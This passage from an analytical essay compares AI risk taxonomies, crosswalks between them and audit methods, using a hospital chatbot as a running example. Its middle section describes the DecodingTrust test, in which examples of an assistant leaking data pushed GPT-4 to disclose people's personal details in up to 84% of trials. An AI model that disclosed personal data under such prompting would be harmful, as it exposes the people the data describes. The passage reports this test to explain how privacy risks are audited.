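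The team then worked with a W3C community group to include both ontologies in the Data Privacy Vocabulary, an existing set of terms for describing how organizations handle personal data. A company can now use one vocabulary to document its duties under data protection law and under the AI Act. IBM's Nexus also takes its definition of risk largely from AIRO and the Data Privacy Vocabulary, according to Vejsbjerg and colleagues.

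Keeping such a vocabulary up to date with the law takes a lot of work. Golpayegani and colleagues worked through seven versions of the Act between April 2021 and July 2024, and the EU amended it again in July 2026. The European standards meant to spell out the Act's requirements are overdue, so the team relied on ISO standards on which the European ones may be based. AIRO and VAIR also leave out the Act's separate rules for general-purpose AI models.

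Golpayegani and colleagues found that most taxonomies exist only as text in research papers, so they are not yet ready for this kind of linking. MIT's is available as spreadsheets, which software can read but which do not state the relations between concepts in a standard way. IBM publishes its Atlas in a form that software can link directly. Eticas does the same with its taxonomy, and maps one of its risks to seven other frameworks.

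### Linking every pair or linking to a hub

Linking *n* taxonomies directly to one another takes *n*(*n* − 1)/2 crosswalks, because each taxonomy needs a link to the other *n* − 1 and each crosswalk serves two taxonomies. The 74 documents in the current MIT Repository would need 2,701 crosswalks. Linking each document to one central scheme, or hub, would take only 74. Adding another document would take 74 new crosswalks with direct links and one with a hub.

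The gap looks similar when measured in individual comparisons. The 74 documents contain 1,725 entries, about 23 each, so linking them all directly means comparing roughly 1.5 million pairs. Using MIT's 24 subdomains as a hub means making 41,400 comparisons. Software can propose the matches in either case, but if people have to verify them, only the hub is realistic for the whole field.

The MIT Repository already works roughly like a hub, because its coders have assigned most of the entries to a subdomain. Supporters of consolidation and of linking can both use this table of codes, but they disagree over whether people should adopt the central categories or use them only to translate between schemes.

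### Why close matches do not chain

Connecting two schemes through a hub means combining two links, which is safe only for some types of match. Exact matches can be combined safely. If a category in one scheme means the same as a hub category, and the hub category means the same as a category in another scheme, then all three mean the same. Broader matches can also be combined when they all run in the same direction. For example, if evasion attacks belong to information security, and information security belongs to a larger category, then evasion attacks also belong to that larger category. Mapping Commons' *Applying Chaining Rules*, a guide to the file format that Nexus uses for its crosswalks, lets software assume this because it will "nearly always hold true", but does not let software chain related matches.

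Close matches are risky to chain, because two categories that each closely match a third may not closely match each other. In IBM's data, for example, "toxic output" is a close match for NIST's category of dangerous, violent or hateful content. The NIST category is a close match for Credo AI's category of content that incites violence or gives instructions for crimes. Chaining the two links would make toxic output a close match for instructions for crimes, but a polite guide to making a bomb gives such instructions without containing any insults. IBM's own record links toxic output to the Credo AI category only as "related".

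Two categories linked through a hub can overlap less with each other than with the hub. Suppose a hub category covers ten kinds of harmful output. One taxonomy's category covers eight of them, and another's covers eight but misses a different two. These two categories share only six kinds. If each covered five of the ten, they might share none.

The SKOS Reference addresses this problem in its definition of a close match, *skos:closeMatch*. It deliberately does not declare the relation transitive, so that software will not chain close matches across more than two schemes and produce "compound errors".

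Links to a hub with broad categories also don't establish how the specific risks under the same category compare. Most links to MIT's subdomains are in effect broader matches, since they place a specific risk under a general heading. Essay cheating and voice cloning, for example, both fall under MIT's subdomain for fraud.

A hub can at least show which links are weak. The Secure Controls Framework, a catalogue of security and privacy measures, serves as a hub for many laws and standards. Its *Set Theory Relationship Mapping (STRM)* (2026) links NIST's AI risk management framework to the catalogue and gives each link a type and a strength score. NIST's first governance heading is a "subset of" one control, scored 10, and "intersects with" two others, each scored 8. A reader who sees "intersects with" knows to read both texts before relying on the match.

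### The hub's own point of view

The objection to a single taxonomy also applies to a hub, because a hub is itself a taxonomy and somebody has to choose its categories. That choice affects which similarities between the other schemes show up. IBM's "toxic output" has two close matches in NIST's scheme but only a related one in MIT's, even though MIT's heading, "exposure to toxic content", sounds much more like it. This is probably because MIT's subdomain also includes advice on illegal acts. IBM's risk would therefore have stronger links to other schemes if the hub used NIST's categories rather than MIT's.

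A crosswalk works less well for harms that have no heading in the hub. Two taxonomies might both list the use of people's data for training without their consent, one of the harms from the Reddit study. If a coder put one entry under privacy and the other under the unfair distribution of benefits, the crosswalk would hide an exact match. A category such as "no way to appeal a decision", which a human rights organization might well want, could easily be lost under "governance failure". Domino and Weedon's complaint about technical headings applies equally to a hub.

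AIRO's perspective is at least explicit, because it comes from the EU AI Act. This helps a company that has to comply with the Act much more than a researcher who wants to compare risks the Act does not regulate.

Bias in a hub does less damage than bias in a taxonomy that replaces the others, because the original categories remain available. But someone has to update the links whenever a taxonomy changes. *Challenges with Semantic Mappings* describes the existing links between scientific and medical vocabularies as scattered, partially overlapping and incomplete. IBM asks users to contribute their own mappings to Nexus, and so depends partly on their goodwill.

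Most organizations do not need the full set of links. A researcher who wants to compare all 74 documents has little choice but to use a hub and accept its categories. The hospital, however, probably needs to connect only its own list, NIST's profile and the requirements of the AI Act. Linking these three directly takes three crosswalks, the same number as linking each to a hub, and avoids chaining close matches through the hub.

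## The view that naming risks is not managing them

The hospital with the medicines chatbot can use a crosswalk to see that "privacy" in one scheme corresponds to "data privacy" in another, but not to find out whether the chatbot will give one patient's phone number to the next. In *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (July 2026), Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar of the auditing company Eticas argue that almost all of the "at least 74" existing taxonomies only list risks. The hard part of an audit is operationalization, the steps that lead from a named risk to a grade the auditor can defend to a regulator. They consider a taxonomy that doesn't help with this work useful only as a glossary.

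They also think many lists are a poor starting point for the work because the lists mix harms with their causes. "Discriminatory outcomes" is a harm, "dataset bias" is a way the harm comes about, and "lack of team diversity" is a cause further back. An auditor would measure the first, probe for the second and recommend changes to the third, but a flat list treats all three as the same kind of entry. Eticas uses only harms as categories and separately records the mechanisms that can produce each one. It splits or merges categories until each needs a single test procedure, which currently gives 70 subcategories. A typical audit covers 10 to 30 of them.

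The figure of 74 makes the field look worse than it is. It comes from the MIT Repository, and Slattery and colleagues deliberately excluded documents about how to assess risks, so most of what remained was bound to be catalogues. Some of the included documents still do more than list risks. Vidgen and colleagues describe a working benchmark, and AIR 2024 has a companion benchmark that Eticas itself praises as an unusual step towards measurement. The complaint fits the Repository well, but the count is poor evidence of how much testing happens elsewhere.

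### From a name to a grade

Eticas demonstrates the missing steps on one risk, the leakage of personally identifiable information such as email addresses. It first matches the risk to seven frameworks, which lets one test result serve as evidence under all seven. It records exact matches with the MIT Repository, AIR 2024, IBM's Atlas and AIUC-1 (a certification standard for AI agents), close matches with NIST's generative AI profile and the Data Privacy Vocabulary, and a narrower match with the EU AI Act's provision on confidentiality attacks. Calling the MIT match exact is generous, since the MIT subdomain also includes AI that correctly guesses private facts and the loss of confidential intellectual property.

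The next step is to separate the ways personal data can leak. In *disclosure*, someone enters personal data into a conversation and the model later reveals it to someone else. In *memorization*, the model reproduces personal data from its training data. Data can also pass between customers who share a system. Eticas has written tests for the first two and lists the third without a test.

For the risk of disclosing personal data, Eticas used published results from *DecodingTrust* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The researchers told the model to protect personal data, put people's details into the conversation history, and then asked for one person's details. They took names and email addresses from the Enron dataset and generated phone numbers, passwords and other details at random. They tested each of 18 types of data 100 times in each setting. In some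 settings they first showed the model examples of an assistant giving such details away, which pushes the model to do the same.

The disclosure rate is the number of trials in which the model revealed the data, divided by the number of trials. Eticas converts each rate into a severity from 0 to 5 using bands set in advance. These are the results for email addresses:

| Test | Disclosure rate | Severity |
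|---|---|---|
| No example of a leak | 0% | 1 (no or trivial concern) |
| One example | 51% | 4 (the model fails most of the time) |
| Three examples | 84% | 5 (the model offers effectively no protection) |

The rates come from GPT-4-0314, a version from March 2023, so they illustrate the method but don't show how current models behave. Eticas also calls them a stand-in for a live audit, because a deployed product can behave differently from a model that researchers query directly.

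The highest severity sets the grade, so the model gets an E, the worst on a scale from A to E. Eticas adds the flag "systemic" because two of the three tests reached severity 3 or above. Leakage was the only privacy risk Eticas assessed, so the E also becomes the grade for privacy as a whole, though Eticas warns that a full assessment would need to test the other privacy risks.

### Why the worst result sets the grade

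The three rates average 45%, which hides what a hospital most needs to know, that the model refuses a plain request but leaks data after a single example. The average can also fall without any improvement in the model. Adding seven easy tests with no leaks would lower it to 13.5%, while the peak would stay at 84%. For the same reason, Eticas calculates a separate rate for each type of data. *DecodingTrust* found Social Security numbers the hardest type to extract, so pooling them with email addresses would understate how often email addresses leak.

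Grading by the peak also has a drawback. Adding more aggressive attacks can worsen the grade but never improve it, so two grades are comparable only if both testers tried equally hard. Chance can affect the grade too. If the trials were independent, 51 leaks in 100 would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 41% to 61%. Severity 5 for disclosure starts at 60%, so that result alone would not rule it out, but the 84% result settles the grade in this case.

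For memorization, severity 5 starts at 30%. A leak rate of 40% would therefore get the top severity if the data came from training, but not if it came from the conversation. Eticas reasons that people who type personal data into a chatbot are somewhat aware of the exposure, whereas people whose details were in the training data are not. This is plausible when users type in their own details. But if a nurse enters a patient's phone number, the patient may know no more about it than someone whose number was in the training data.

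"Severity" is also slightly misleading, because the number mostly reflects how often a safeguard fails under test. It does not include how often anyone would try such an attack on the hospital's chatbot, or how much a leak would hurt the patient. Eticas partly allows for this by letting auditors in regulated settings raise the severity after a single leak, whatever the failure rate.

### What one worked example can prove

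Eticas sells audits, so it has an interest in concluding that listing risks is the easy part of managing them, and it declares this interest in the paper. It has published 32 of its 70 subcategories but withholds most of the mechanisms, tests and severity bands, arguing that showing one risk in full proves the method is real. The company says its taxonomy draws on audits of more than fifty systems in twelve sectors, but its audit data are private, so outsiders cannot check how well the method worked on those systems.

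The severity bands are the weakest part of the published example. Eticas calls them a "first-pass calibration" and expects to refine them. The benchmark gives no reason to start severity 5 at 60%. If it started at 90%, the same model's highest severity would have been 4. Eticas argues that other auditors can attach their own tests to its risk names and that the results will remain comparable "at the conceptual level". But two auditors who used the same names with different bands could still give one model different grades, and a client who saw only the grades would not know why.

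Leakage is also one of the easiest risks to measure, because a computer can repeat a trial a hundred times and check whether an email address appears in the output. Eticas has run its whole procedure on selected risks in two of its five core areas, privacy and bias. Neither run shows how to grade the concentration of power or the devaluation of human effort, both of which are on MIT's list. Researchers can't run repeated trials on a labour market, and the damage depends on what thousands of employers do with AI as well as on any one model.

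Eticas's procedure lets an auditor record a document or a judgement instead of a number, which would help with risks such as poor governance, but the grade would then depend much more on the auditor's opinion. Eticas does not grade some legal questions, and it treats copyright and patents as outside what an audit of a system can measure.

The paper's criticism of the Repository is milder than its opening suggests. Eticas complains that the database repeats equivalent risks and is too large for planning an audit, but it calls this "the cost of comprehensiveness" rather than a flaw in a meta-review. The complaint about size applies to the 1,725 entries, not to the 24 subdomains, which are fewer than Eticas's own 70 subcategories. Eticas also accepts that large catalogues benefit research, while audits need something narrower. Its criticism is therefore reasonable when applied to anyone who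 treats a catalogue as a finished risk assessment, but much weaker when applied to the people who compiled it.

There is also little agreement about what risk management involves beyond naming risks. *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (2025), the study behind MIT's taxonomy of measures against AI risks, found that all 13 of its source documents discussed risk management but defined it inconsistently. It classified 125 of the 831 measures (15%) as risk management. It also cites a 2023 survey in which 26% of AI experts answered "I don't know" about "enterprise risk management", the highest share for any practice.

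### Whether a shared list has to come first

Slattery and colleagues concede the critics' main point in the April 2025 version of their preprint. They write that no widely accepted framework exists for determining when an AI system poses a specific risk, and that theirs does not offer criteria for this either. They want objective and legally defensible standards, without which they say audits may be "frivolous or perfunctory". But they reply to the critics that such standards first require a comprehensive, shared understanding of the risks.

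In their discussion of auditors in the 2026 article, Slattery and colleagues leave out the concession but keep a version of the reply. They call the Repository a foundation for developing objective audit standards and suggest that organizations can demonstrate due diligence by documenting how they address each relevant subdomain. This advice is risky until those standards exist, because the hospital could write a sensible paragraph under all 24 headings without testing whether its chatbot gets doses right.

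*Standardized Threat Taxonomy for AI Security, Governance, and Regulatory Compliance* (2025) argues more strongly for taxonomies, calling robust quantitative assessment of AI risk "impossible" without a valid, comprehensive one. Model inversion, for example, is an attack that recovers private training data from a model. It is technically a privacy breach, but it harms the company through fines and a damaged reputation, which a purely technical analysis can miss.

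The argument works for a company that wants to estimate its total expected loss from AI. The company would multiply the probability of each scenario by its cost and add up the results:

expected loss = *p*₁*L*₁ + *p*₂*L*₂ + … + *p*ₙ*L*ₙ

Here *p* is the probability of a scenario and *L* is the loss it would cause. A missing scenario makes the total too low, and two overlapping scenarios can make it too high, so the list has to be complete and free of duplicates. (MIT's subdomains overlap, so they would not do for this sum as they stand.)

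Measuring a single risk requires much less. *DecodingTrust* introduced its leakage test in June 2023, 14 months before the first version of the Repository. To show that the concern was practical, it cited an incident in which Samsung employees had put the company's private code into ChatGPT. An incident like this can supply the clear idea of one failure that such a test needs.

#### Starting with the system

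An auditor can also examine the system before consulting a list. *AI Auditing* (Galdon Clavell, 2024), a checklist written for a programme of the European Data Protection Board, follows this order. The auditor first compiles a model card, which records the system's purpose, data, outputs and known effects. The auditor then prepares a system map, which shows how the model fits into the wider product and into the decisions people make with it. After these two steps, the auditor works through a list of 17 sources of bias, from unrepresentative samples to staff who trust a machine too readily.

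Galdon Clavell accepts that an inspector may not have time for the whole list. The essential steps are to define the groups at risk of discrimination, test the outputs, examine the training data and calculate fairness measures. Suppose the hospital's chatbot gives wrong advice about doses to 6% of patients who write in a second language and 3% of everyone else. The risk difference is three percentage points (6% − 3%) and the risk ratio is two (6% ÷ 3%). The hospital can calculate both without a general taxonomy of AI risk, though it still has to decide how large a gap it will accept.

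Eticas's current method also starts with a specific system. The auditor then takes definitions, tests and severity bands from the company's shared material, and so doesn't have to define leakage again for each audit. This matters more to a company that does many audits than to a hospital that does one.

A more thorough way of starting with the system comes from safety engineering. Leveson and Thomas developed System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which treats safety as a property of a whole system, including the people who run it. Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, applied it to an automated insulin pump, an image generator that artists use for storyboards, and a Dutch system that predicts sepsis in premature babies. For the sepsis system, the analysis went roughly as follows:

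1. List the losses that matter to the people involved. These were a baby's death or injury, wasted time, damage to a physician's credibility, and loss of patient privacy.
2. Set the boundaries of the analysis and draw a diagram of who or what controls each part of the process, and what feedback they receive.
3. Ask how each action could become unsafe, for example because someone takes it too late or fails to take it. The system might raise a false alarm, or the data team might choose the wrong clinical variables.
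4. Work out how this could happen and what harm could follow. A physician who does not understand the reason for an alarm might order the wrong test.
5. Write safety requirements that would prevent it.

The diagram showed a problem that a category name would probably miss. The system is supposed to advise physicians, who make the final decision. But if the hospital requires them to use it, the system starts to constrain their decisions, and the analysts have to treat it as a controller. MIT's subdomain "overreliance and unsafe use" covers this problem in general terms but does not identify the hospital's rule as the cause.

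This kind of analysis is slow. For the insulin pump, the lead author met two researchers every month for eight months. The image generator analysis required eight interviews and a workshop with 15 people. The lead author carried out all three analyses, and no comparison team worked from a checklist, so it is unclear how many of the same hazards a team could have found more quickly that way.

Rismani and colleagues also used lists. They recommend starting with existing taxonomies, industry regulations and consultation with affected communities, because the harms of AI go well beyond the deaths and property damage that safety engineers usually consider. For the image generator, the losses included creativity and diversity. The lead author also checked the resulting hazards against the literature. Lists therefore helped at the start and end of the process, but the analysts could draw on several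 and did not need a single agreed one.

STPA can also produce requirements to check when a risk has no obvious failure rate. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) applies it to the most advanced AI systems. One resulting requirement is that safeguards and oversight must always match or exceed the deployed model's actual capabilities and autonomy. A developer can act on this more easily than on the label "loss of control", although someone still has to measure the capabilities and judge whether the safeguards are adequate.

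The prerequisite claim is therefore too strong for an audit of one system, where a list is a helpful prompt but not a requirement. It is more convincing for standards that many auditors are meant to share, because they must agree on what a risk is before they can agree on when a system poses it. A general list can also raise questions that an audit of an existing system leaves out. Galdon Clavell acknowledges that such an audit does not prompt anyone to ask whether the system should exist.

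## Whether consolidation has reduced fragmentation

A shared list helps auditors agree on what a risk is only if they use it, or can at least translate their own categories into it. Since the MIT Repository came out in August 2024, people have published more AI risk schemes and have also built more links between them. Whether the field is now less fragmented depends on which of four things one measures:

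- the number of schemes in use
- the share of new schemes that reuse existing categories
- how far schemes agree on what to cover
- the number of crosswalks between schemes

These four measures can move in opposite directions. If ten organizations each published a taxonomy and mapped it to the same hub, there would be ten more taxonomies but also ten more crosswalks. Nobody seems to have tracked any of the measures systematically, so most of the evidence comes from the MIT team's publications about its own databases.

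### What the rise from 43 to 74 documents shows

The Repository grew by 31 documents between August 2024 and December 2025. Many of the additions were older documents that the team had missed, so the increase overstates the number of new schemes. The table sorts the additions by the publication years that Slattery and colleagues give.

| Version | Documents added | From 2018–2023 | From 2024 | From 2025 |
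|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (December 2024) | 13 | 7 | 6 | 0 |
| 3 (April 2025) | 9 | 0 | 4 | 5 |
| 4 (December 2025) | 9 | 0 | 4 | 5 |
| Total | 31 | 7 | 14 | 10 |

Version 2 mostly added documents older than the Repository itself, including a 2018 review of research on the safety of artificial general intelligence. Only one of its additions, China's framework from September 2024, is clearly newer. Together with another document from October 2024 and the ten from 2025, about a dozen of the 31 documents appeared after the Repository did. The count is approximate because the MIT AI Risk Initiative's update notes and the database give different years for three documents.

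The total of 74 also overstates the number of separate schemes, because the Repository keeps old versions. It holds versions 0.5 and 1.0 of the MLCommons benchmark, and the 2024 and 2025 editions of the *International AI Safety Report*. Two of the 74 documents contained no distinct risk categories.

The Repository probably misses many recent schemes. Its team ran a systematic search once, in April 2024, and has since relied on recommendations. The database has 25 documents from 2023, 23 from 2024 and only 10 from 2025. The drop in 2025 is more likely due to the lack of a systematic search than to a decline in new taxonomies.

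The recommendations are hard to interpret. The team accepted 22 of the 44 it received between May 2024 and March 2025 (50%), but only 9 of the 78 it received between March and December 2025 (12%). The team rejects documents that merely discuss or cite existing frameworks, so the fall could mean that more authors are reusing other people's categories, as supporters of consolidation want. It could equally mean that a better-known project attracts less suitable suggestions. The MIT AI Risk Initiative keeps a public record of what it has included and excluded, so an outsider could go through the rejected documents to find out.

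The evidence of growth is better for frameworks that list measures against AI risks. For its 2026 database of such measures, the MIT AI Risk Initiative screened more than 12,000 records and included 47 documents published between 2018 and 2026. About half were from 2025. Unlike the Repository's search, this one covered the recent years.

Companies have been adding frameworks too. The second update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) counts at least 12 AI companies with a frontier safety framework, which describes the tests and safeguards a developer plans to use as its models become more capable. That number more than doubled in 2025, probably in part because companies promised in Seoul in 2024 to each set their own thresholds. An international agreement can therefore increase the number of frameworks if it asks each company to write its own.

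This evidence doesn't show how many schemes people use, but it gives no sign that the number is falling. The MIT AI Risk Initiative still describes research on AI risks as "fragmented" across papers, reports and overlapping frameworks. The initiative has some incentive to say so, since fragmentation is the reason for its work, but it also has an incentive to report that its work has succeeded.

### Whether new schemes reuse old categories

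Slattery and colleagues hope their review will reduce duplication, such as another taxonomy that includes socioeconomic and environmental harms. To test whether it has, someone would have to calculate what share of the schemes published since August 2024 adopted existing categories. No such figure exists, and it can't be calculated from the Repository, which leaves out documents that propose no classification of their own, including any that simply adopt MIT's 24 subdomains.

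Individual frameworks have reused existing risk categories. *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* cites a control from the Unified Control Framework, which Eisenberg and colleagues published in 2025. The control calls for a system to validate an AI's alignment, and the framework links it to the risk of "AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values", the exact name of a subdomain in MIT's Repository. A company that uses the framework can therefore look up that risk in the Repository under the same name.

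Risto Uuk and Peter Slattery, who both worked on the Repository, also helped write a 2025 taxonomy of systemic risks from general-purpose AI, which became one of the 31 additions. Systemic risk has a specific meaning in EU law, which is a good reason to treat it separately, but most people who write a new taxonomy could give a good reason for it.

### Whether schemes agree more than they did

Frameworks cover an average of 8 of the 24 subdomains, the same as in April 2025. If a shared reference were filling the gaps in narrower schemes, newer frameworks should cover more. The range has widened slightly, from 2–19 subdomains to 1–20. Multi-agent risks now appear in 7% of the documents, up from 5%, and AI welfare in two documents, up from one.

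This is weaker evidence of stagnation than it appears, because the average includes every old document. Suppose the 65 documents in the April 2025 version covered exactly 8 subdomains on average, and the nine added since then covered 12. The new average would be

(65 × 8 + 9 × 12) ÷ 74 ≈ 8.49

which still rounds to 8. New frameworks could have become 50% broader without changing the published figure. Averages for each publication year would show whether this had happened, and the data to calculate them are public.

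Frameworks can also cover more subdomains without agreeing more on which ones to include. Two frameworks that each cover eight subdomains might share all eight or none, and if both had chosen at random, they would share between two and three on average. A proper measure of agreement would take each pair of frameworks and divide the number of subdomains both cover by the number that at least one covers.

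It may be becoming more common for documents to define "risk". Only 8 of the 65 documents in the April 2025 version did so, compared with 4 of the 9 added in December. These four definitions differ, however. Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI combine the probability of a harm with its severity. Chin (2025) refers to the effect of uncertainty on an objective. The other two, from MITRE and the British government, describe risks as negative outcomes, without mentioning probability.

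Official standards contain the same split, so a better literature review is unlikely to end it. Leone de Castris distinguishes two approaches in *Developing a taxonomy of AI risks for organisations*. ISO's standards on managing AI define risk as the effect of uncertainty on an organization's objectives, which can be good or bad. The EU AI Act follows the tradition of product safety, in which risk combines the probability and severity of harm to people, property or the environment. A hospital could include a chatbot's chance of saving money in its risk assessment under the first approach, but would consider only the harm it might cause under the second.

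Disagreement about how to manage AI risks may be more fundamental than disagreement about what to call them. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), a review of the literature on each stage of managing risks from the most advanced AI, reports a lack of stable scientific consensus. It adds that developers' emerging safety practices often depart from established risk management frameworks and may even undermine them. A common list of risk names would not resolve most of these problems.

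### More links, and some of them circular

The clearest progress has been in linking risk taxonomies to other resources, although nobody has counted the links. In July 2025 an early draft of *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* described risk taxonomies as "starting to be mapped" to collections of laws, records of incidents, and tools such as IBM's Nexus. MIT's researchers and CSET have since done so for their collection of laws and policies, and MIT has classified each of its 2,206 mitigation measures by the risk it addresses. Only 7 of the 13 documents in MIT's first collection of measures had explicitly classified their measures this way.

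Most of these link a taxonomy to some other material, such as a law. This makes the taxonomy more useful but doesn't map it to other taxonomies. Crosswalks between risk taxonomies are still much rarer, and IBM's Nexus is the main example.

The merged references have also begun to include or cite one another. The Repository includes the atlas by Bagehorn and colleagues at IBM, and IBM's Nexus contains links to MIT's subdomains. The Repository also includes AIR 2024, itself a synthesis, and the *International AI Safety Report*, which cites MIT's resources, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative.

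Such loops help readers move between schemes, but they make repeated mentions even less reliable as a sign of agreement. Leone de Castris's taxonomy, for example, draws on both China's framework and the Repository, which contains that framework. A risk that China's cybersecurity committee named once could therefore appear in three documents and look like agreement among three groups of experts.

### New schemes as a cure for too many schemes

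Leone de Castris of the Alan Turing Institute wrote the taxonomy for Britain's AI Standards Hub. It is intended as a "harmonised" taxonomy for organizations that adopt AI, and is based on a comparison of two ISO standards, NIST's risk management framework and China's framework. It uses its own categories rather than MIT's, grouping risks by whether they come from the data, the model, other hardware and software, or the interaction between the system and its surroundings. For each group, it lists risk sources and the hazards that may result.

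MIT's scheme has one subdomain for a leak of patient data, while the AI Standards Hub's table lists "information leak" under data, the model and other components, which would suit a hospital engineer who has to work out what to fix. The table has no heading for job losses or the concentration of power, which a hospital can do little about. Leone de Castris calls the mapping tentative and non-exhaustive. It seems a reasonable tool for its purpose, but it adds another set of categories without showing how they correspond to MIT's.

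MIT's team has done something similar for the measures that organizations take against AI risks. *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* complains of "overlapping, incomplete, and sometimes incompatible" frameworks and responds with a taxonomy of its own. The researchers tried grouping measures by stage of risk management, by stage of the system's life, by who carries them out, by the risk addressed, and by whether they target technology or people. They settled on a mixture of the second and the last, with four categories:

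| Category | Measures | Share of 831 |
|---|---|---|
| Governance and oversight | 248 | 30% |
| Technical and security | 101 | 12% |
| Operational process | 295 | 36% |
| Transparency and accountability | 171 | 21% |
| Not classified | 16 | 2% |

These shares depend heavily on which documents the team picked. Two government publications, NIST's generative AI profile and a British paper on safety processes, supplied 373 of the 831 measures (45%). The team chose 13 well-known documents without a systematic search and called the result preliminary.

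In 2026, the MIT AI Risk Initiative replaced its 2025 scheme with one based on a systematic search and feedback from 45 experts. The new version sorts each measure by what it aims to achieve and how it brings about change. It also classifies each one by four existing taxonomies, which cover who acts, when, against which risk and at which stage of risk management. This improves the method, and reusing existing taxonomies is what advocates of consolidation recommend. But *When AI Fails, What Works?* had already added its own categories to the four in the 2025 scheme, so comparing its results with the new database requires translating between two taxonomies from the same team.

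The 2026 version also includes PRIMER, a proposed standard for describing measures consistently. If organizations adopt it, later reviewers will have less translating to do between different descriptions; otherwise, it will only add to the existing proposals.

### Why the originals stay in use

The MIT team could retire its own taxonomy of measures, but it can't withdraw NIST's profile or China's framework, and their publishers are unlikely to do so just because a university has summarized them. The IAPP article is right to call the Repository a synthesis, but the documents it synthesizes still exist alongside it.

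Many of the original frameworks also serve purposes that the merged list can't. MLCommons needs categories it can write test prompts for, and a company that must comply with the EU AI Act needs the Act's own terms. Neither would gain much from switching to the merged list's 24 broad subdomains.

Citations also give researchers a clear incentive to publish new taxonomies rather than reuse existing ones. In November 2025, Google Scholar showed 1,106 citations for Weidinger and colleagues' 2021 taxonomy and 668 for their 2022 one. Even the twentieth most cited document in the Repository had 122. A researcher who writes a successful taxonomy can expect citations for years, while one who applies somebody else's categories adds to that person's count. These are the most successful cases, however, and citations don't prove why anyone wrote a taxonomy.

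Supporters of consolidation can reply that fragmentation is a problem because people can't compare results, so a new scheme adds little to it if it has a published mapping to a shared scheme. The AI Standards Hub could probably produce such a mapping in an afternoon. "Inaccurate outputs" would go under MIT's "false or misleading information", and "information leak" under "compromise of privacy". "Illegal outputs" would take more thought, because MIT spreads illegal content over several subdomains.

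This reply is persuasive as advice to people who write taxonomies, but it paints too favorable a picture of what has happened since 2024, because authors have mostly left the mapping to others. MIT's coders loosely map the documents they include, but a new scheme may wait months or years for someone to recommend it for inclusion.

### What happened in other fields

#### AI ethics principles

AI ethics went through the same process a few years earlier. In 2019, Jobin, Ienca and Vayena reviewed 84 documents that set out ethical principles for AI. Five principles appeared in more than half of them: transparency, justice and fairness, non-maleficence (avoiding harm), responsibility, and privacy. No principle appeared in all 84, and the documents differed on what the principles meant and how to put them into practice.

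In the same year, Floridi and Cowls merged 47 principles from six prominent documents into five: beneficence, non-maleficence, autonomy, justice and explicability. The two sets of five share only non-maleficence and justice by name, though explicability covers much of what the other set calls transparency and responsibility, so comparing even these summaries required mapping the terms of one onto the other.

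New lists of principles kept appearing after both papers. In 2023, Corrêa and colleagues reviewed 200 documents and sorted their contents into 17 principles. Part of the increase from 84 documents must come from a wider search, as with the Repository. Governments agreed on some common texts, including the OECD's principles in 2019 and a UNESCO recommendation that 193 member states adopted in 2021. But these agreements didn't oblige any company or university to give up its own list, and publishing one was an easy way to show concern about ethics.

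#### Sustainability reporting

Companies that wanted to report on their environmental and social effects used to face a similar confusion of standards, but in that field some of the organizations behind the standards merged. The Sustainability Accounting Standards Board (SASB) and the International Integrated Reporting Council (IIRC) merged in 2021. The following year, the combined body and the Climate Disclosure Standards Board both became part of the IFRS Foundation, which oversees the accounting standards that most countries use. The foundation had set up the International Sustainability Standards Board (ISSB) to write a common set of standards, and the ISSB issued its first two in June 2023.

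Investors had pushed for this because they wanted to compare companies. The international association of securities regulators endorsed the result, and national regulators can make the standards compulsory, as they do with accounting rules. The organizations that wrote the older standards had good reason to join a body with this backing rather than compete with it. Publishers of AI risk taxonomies face no comparable pressure.

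Even so, the merger reduced the number of organizations more than the number of schemes. The SASB standards survive under the ISSB, which tells companies to consider them when deciding what to report. The Global Reporting Initiative, whose standards cover a company's effects on the world as well as on its investors, stayed independent. The European Union wrote its own standards. Differences of purpose survived even though consolidation had money and legal authority behind it.

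#### Identifiers for software flaws

In the 1990s, each company that sold security software had its own names for flaws in computer programs, so a customer with two scanners couldn't easily tell whether both had found the same flaw. David Mann and Steven Christey of MITRE proposed a common list in 1999, and MITRE launched Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) later that year. Each flaw on the list gets a number that anyone can add to their own records.

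Under CVE, every vulnerability database could stay open and keep its own categories. The US government paid for the list, and in 2002 NIST advised federal agencies to favour products that used CVE numbers, which gave sellers of security software a commercial reason to add them. Hundreds of organizations, including large software companies, can now assign the numbers. Relying on one funder is risky, though. In April 2025 the government extended the contract only hours before it would have lapsed. When the European Union opened its own database the following month, it gave flaws new identifiers but listed the CVE numbers beside them.

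CVE is an encouraging precedent for linking AI risk schemes while keeping them all, but AI risk categories are harder to match than software flaws. A CVE number refers to a particular flaw in a particular product, and two engineers can usually establish whether they are looking at the same one. There is no similar test for whether two schemes mean the same thing by "loss of human agency". CVE-style numbers would suit individual AI incidents much better than categories of risk. Two databases could file a chatbot's wrong advice under different headings, and a shared number would still show that they were describing the same event.

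## Who uses the merged references, and for what

CVE numbers spread partly because NIST advised US agencies to favour products that used them. Nobody has to use the MIT Repository, AIR 2024 or IBM's AI Risk Atlas, so their uptake depends on people finding them useful. Evidence that people do find them useful falls into five grades, which the table illustrates with the hospital's medicines chatbot.

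| Grade | What the evidence shows | What it would look like at the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Reach | People have seen the reference | A pharmacist visits the website |
| 2. Citation | A document names it | The hospital's AI policy mentions it in a footnote |
| 3. Reuse | Someone has built its categories into another tool or dataset | The hospital's risk form uses the 24 subdomains as headings |
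| 4. Changed decision | Someone acted differently because of it | Staff notice "unequal performance across groups" on the list, test for it and delay the launch |
| 5. Less harm | Fewer people came to harm, or the harm was milder | Fewer patients get wrong advice about doses |

A use can reach one grade without reaching the next. For example, the hospital could put all 24 headings on its form and still launch the chatbot as planned. The fourth grade is also hard to prove, because it requires knowing what the staff would have done without the list. Some documented uses of the merged references reach the third grade, but none clearly reaches the fourth.

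### Reach and citation

The MIT AI Risk Initiative reports more than 370,000 website users and more than 800,000 views, or about two views per user. It also counts over 4,500 links from other websites and 5,000 newsletter followers. These numbers are large for a research database, but the website also hosts the initiative's incident tracker, its collection of measures against AI risks and its map of AI laws, so some visitors probably never opened the list of risks.

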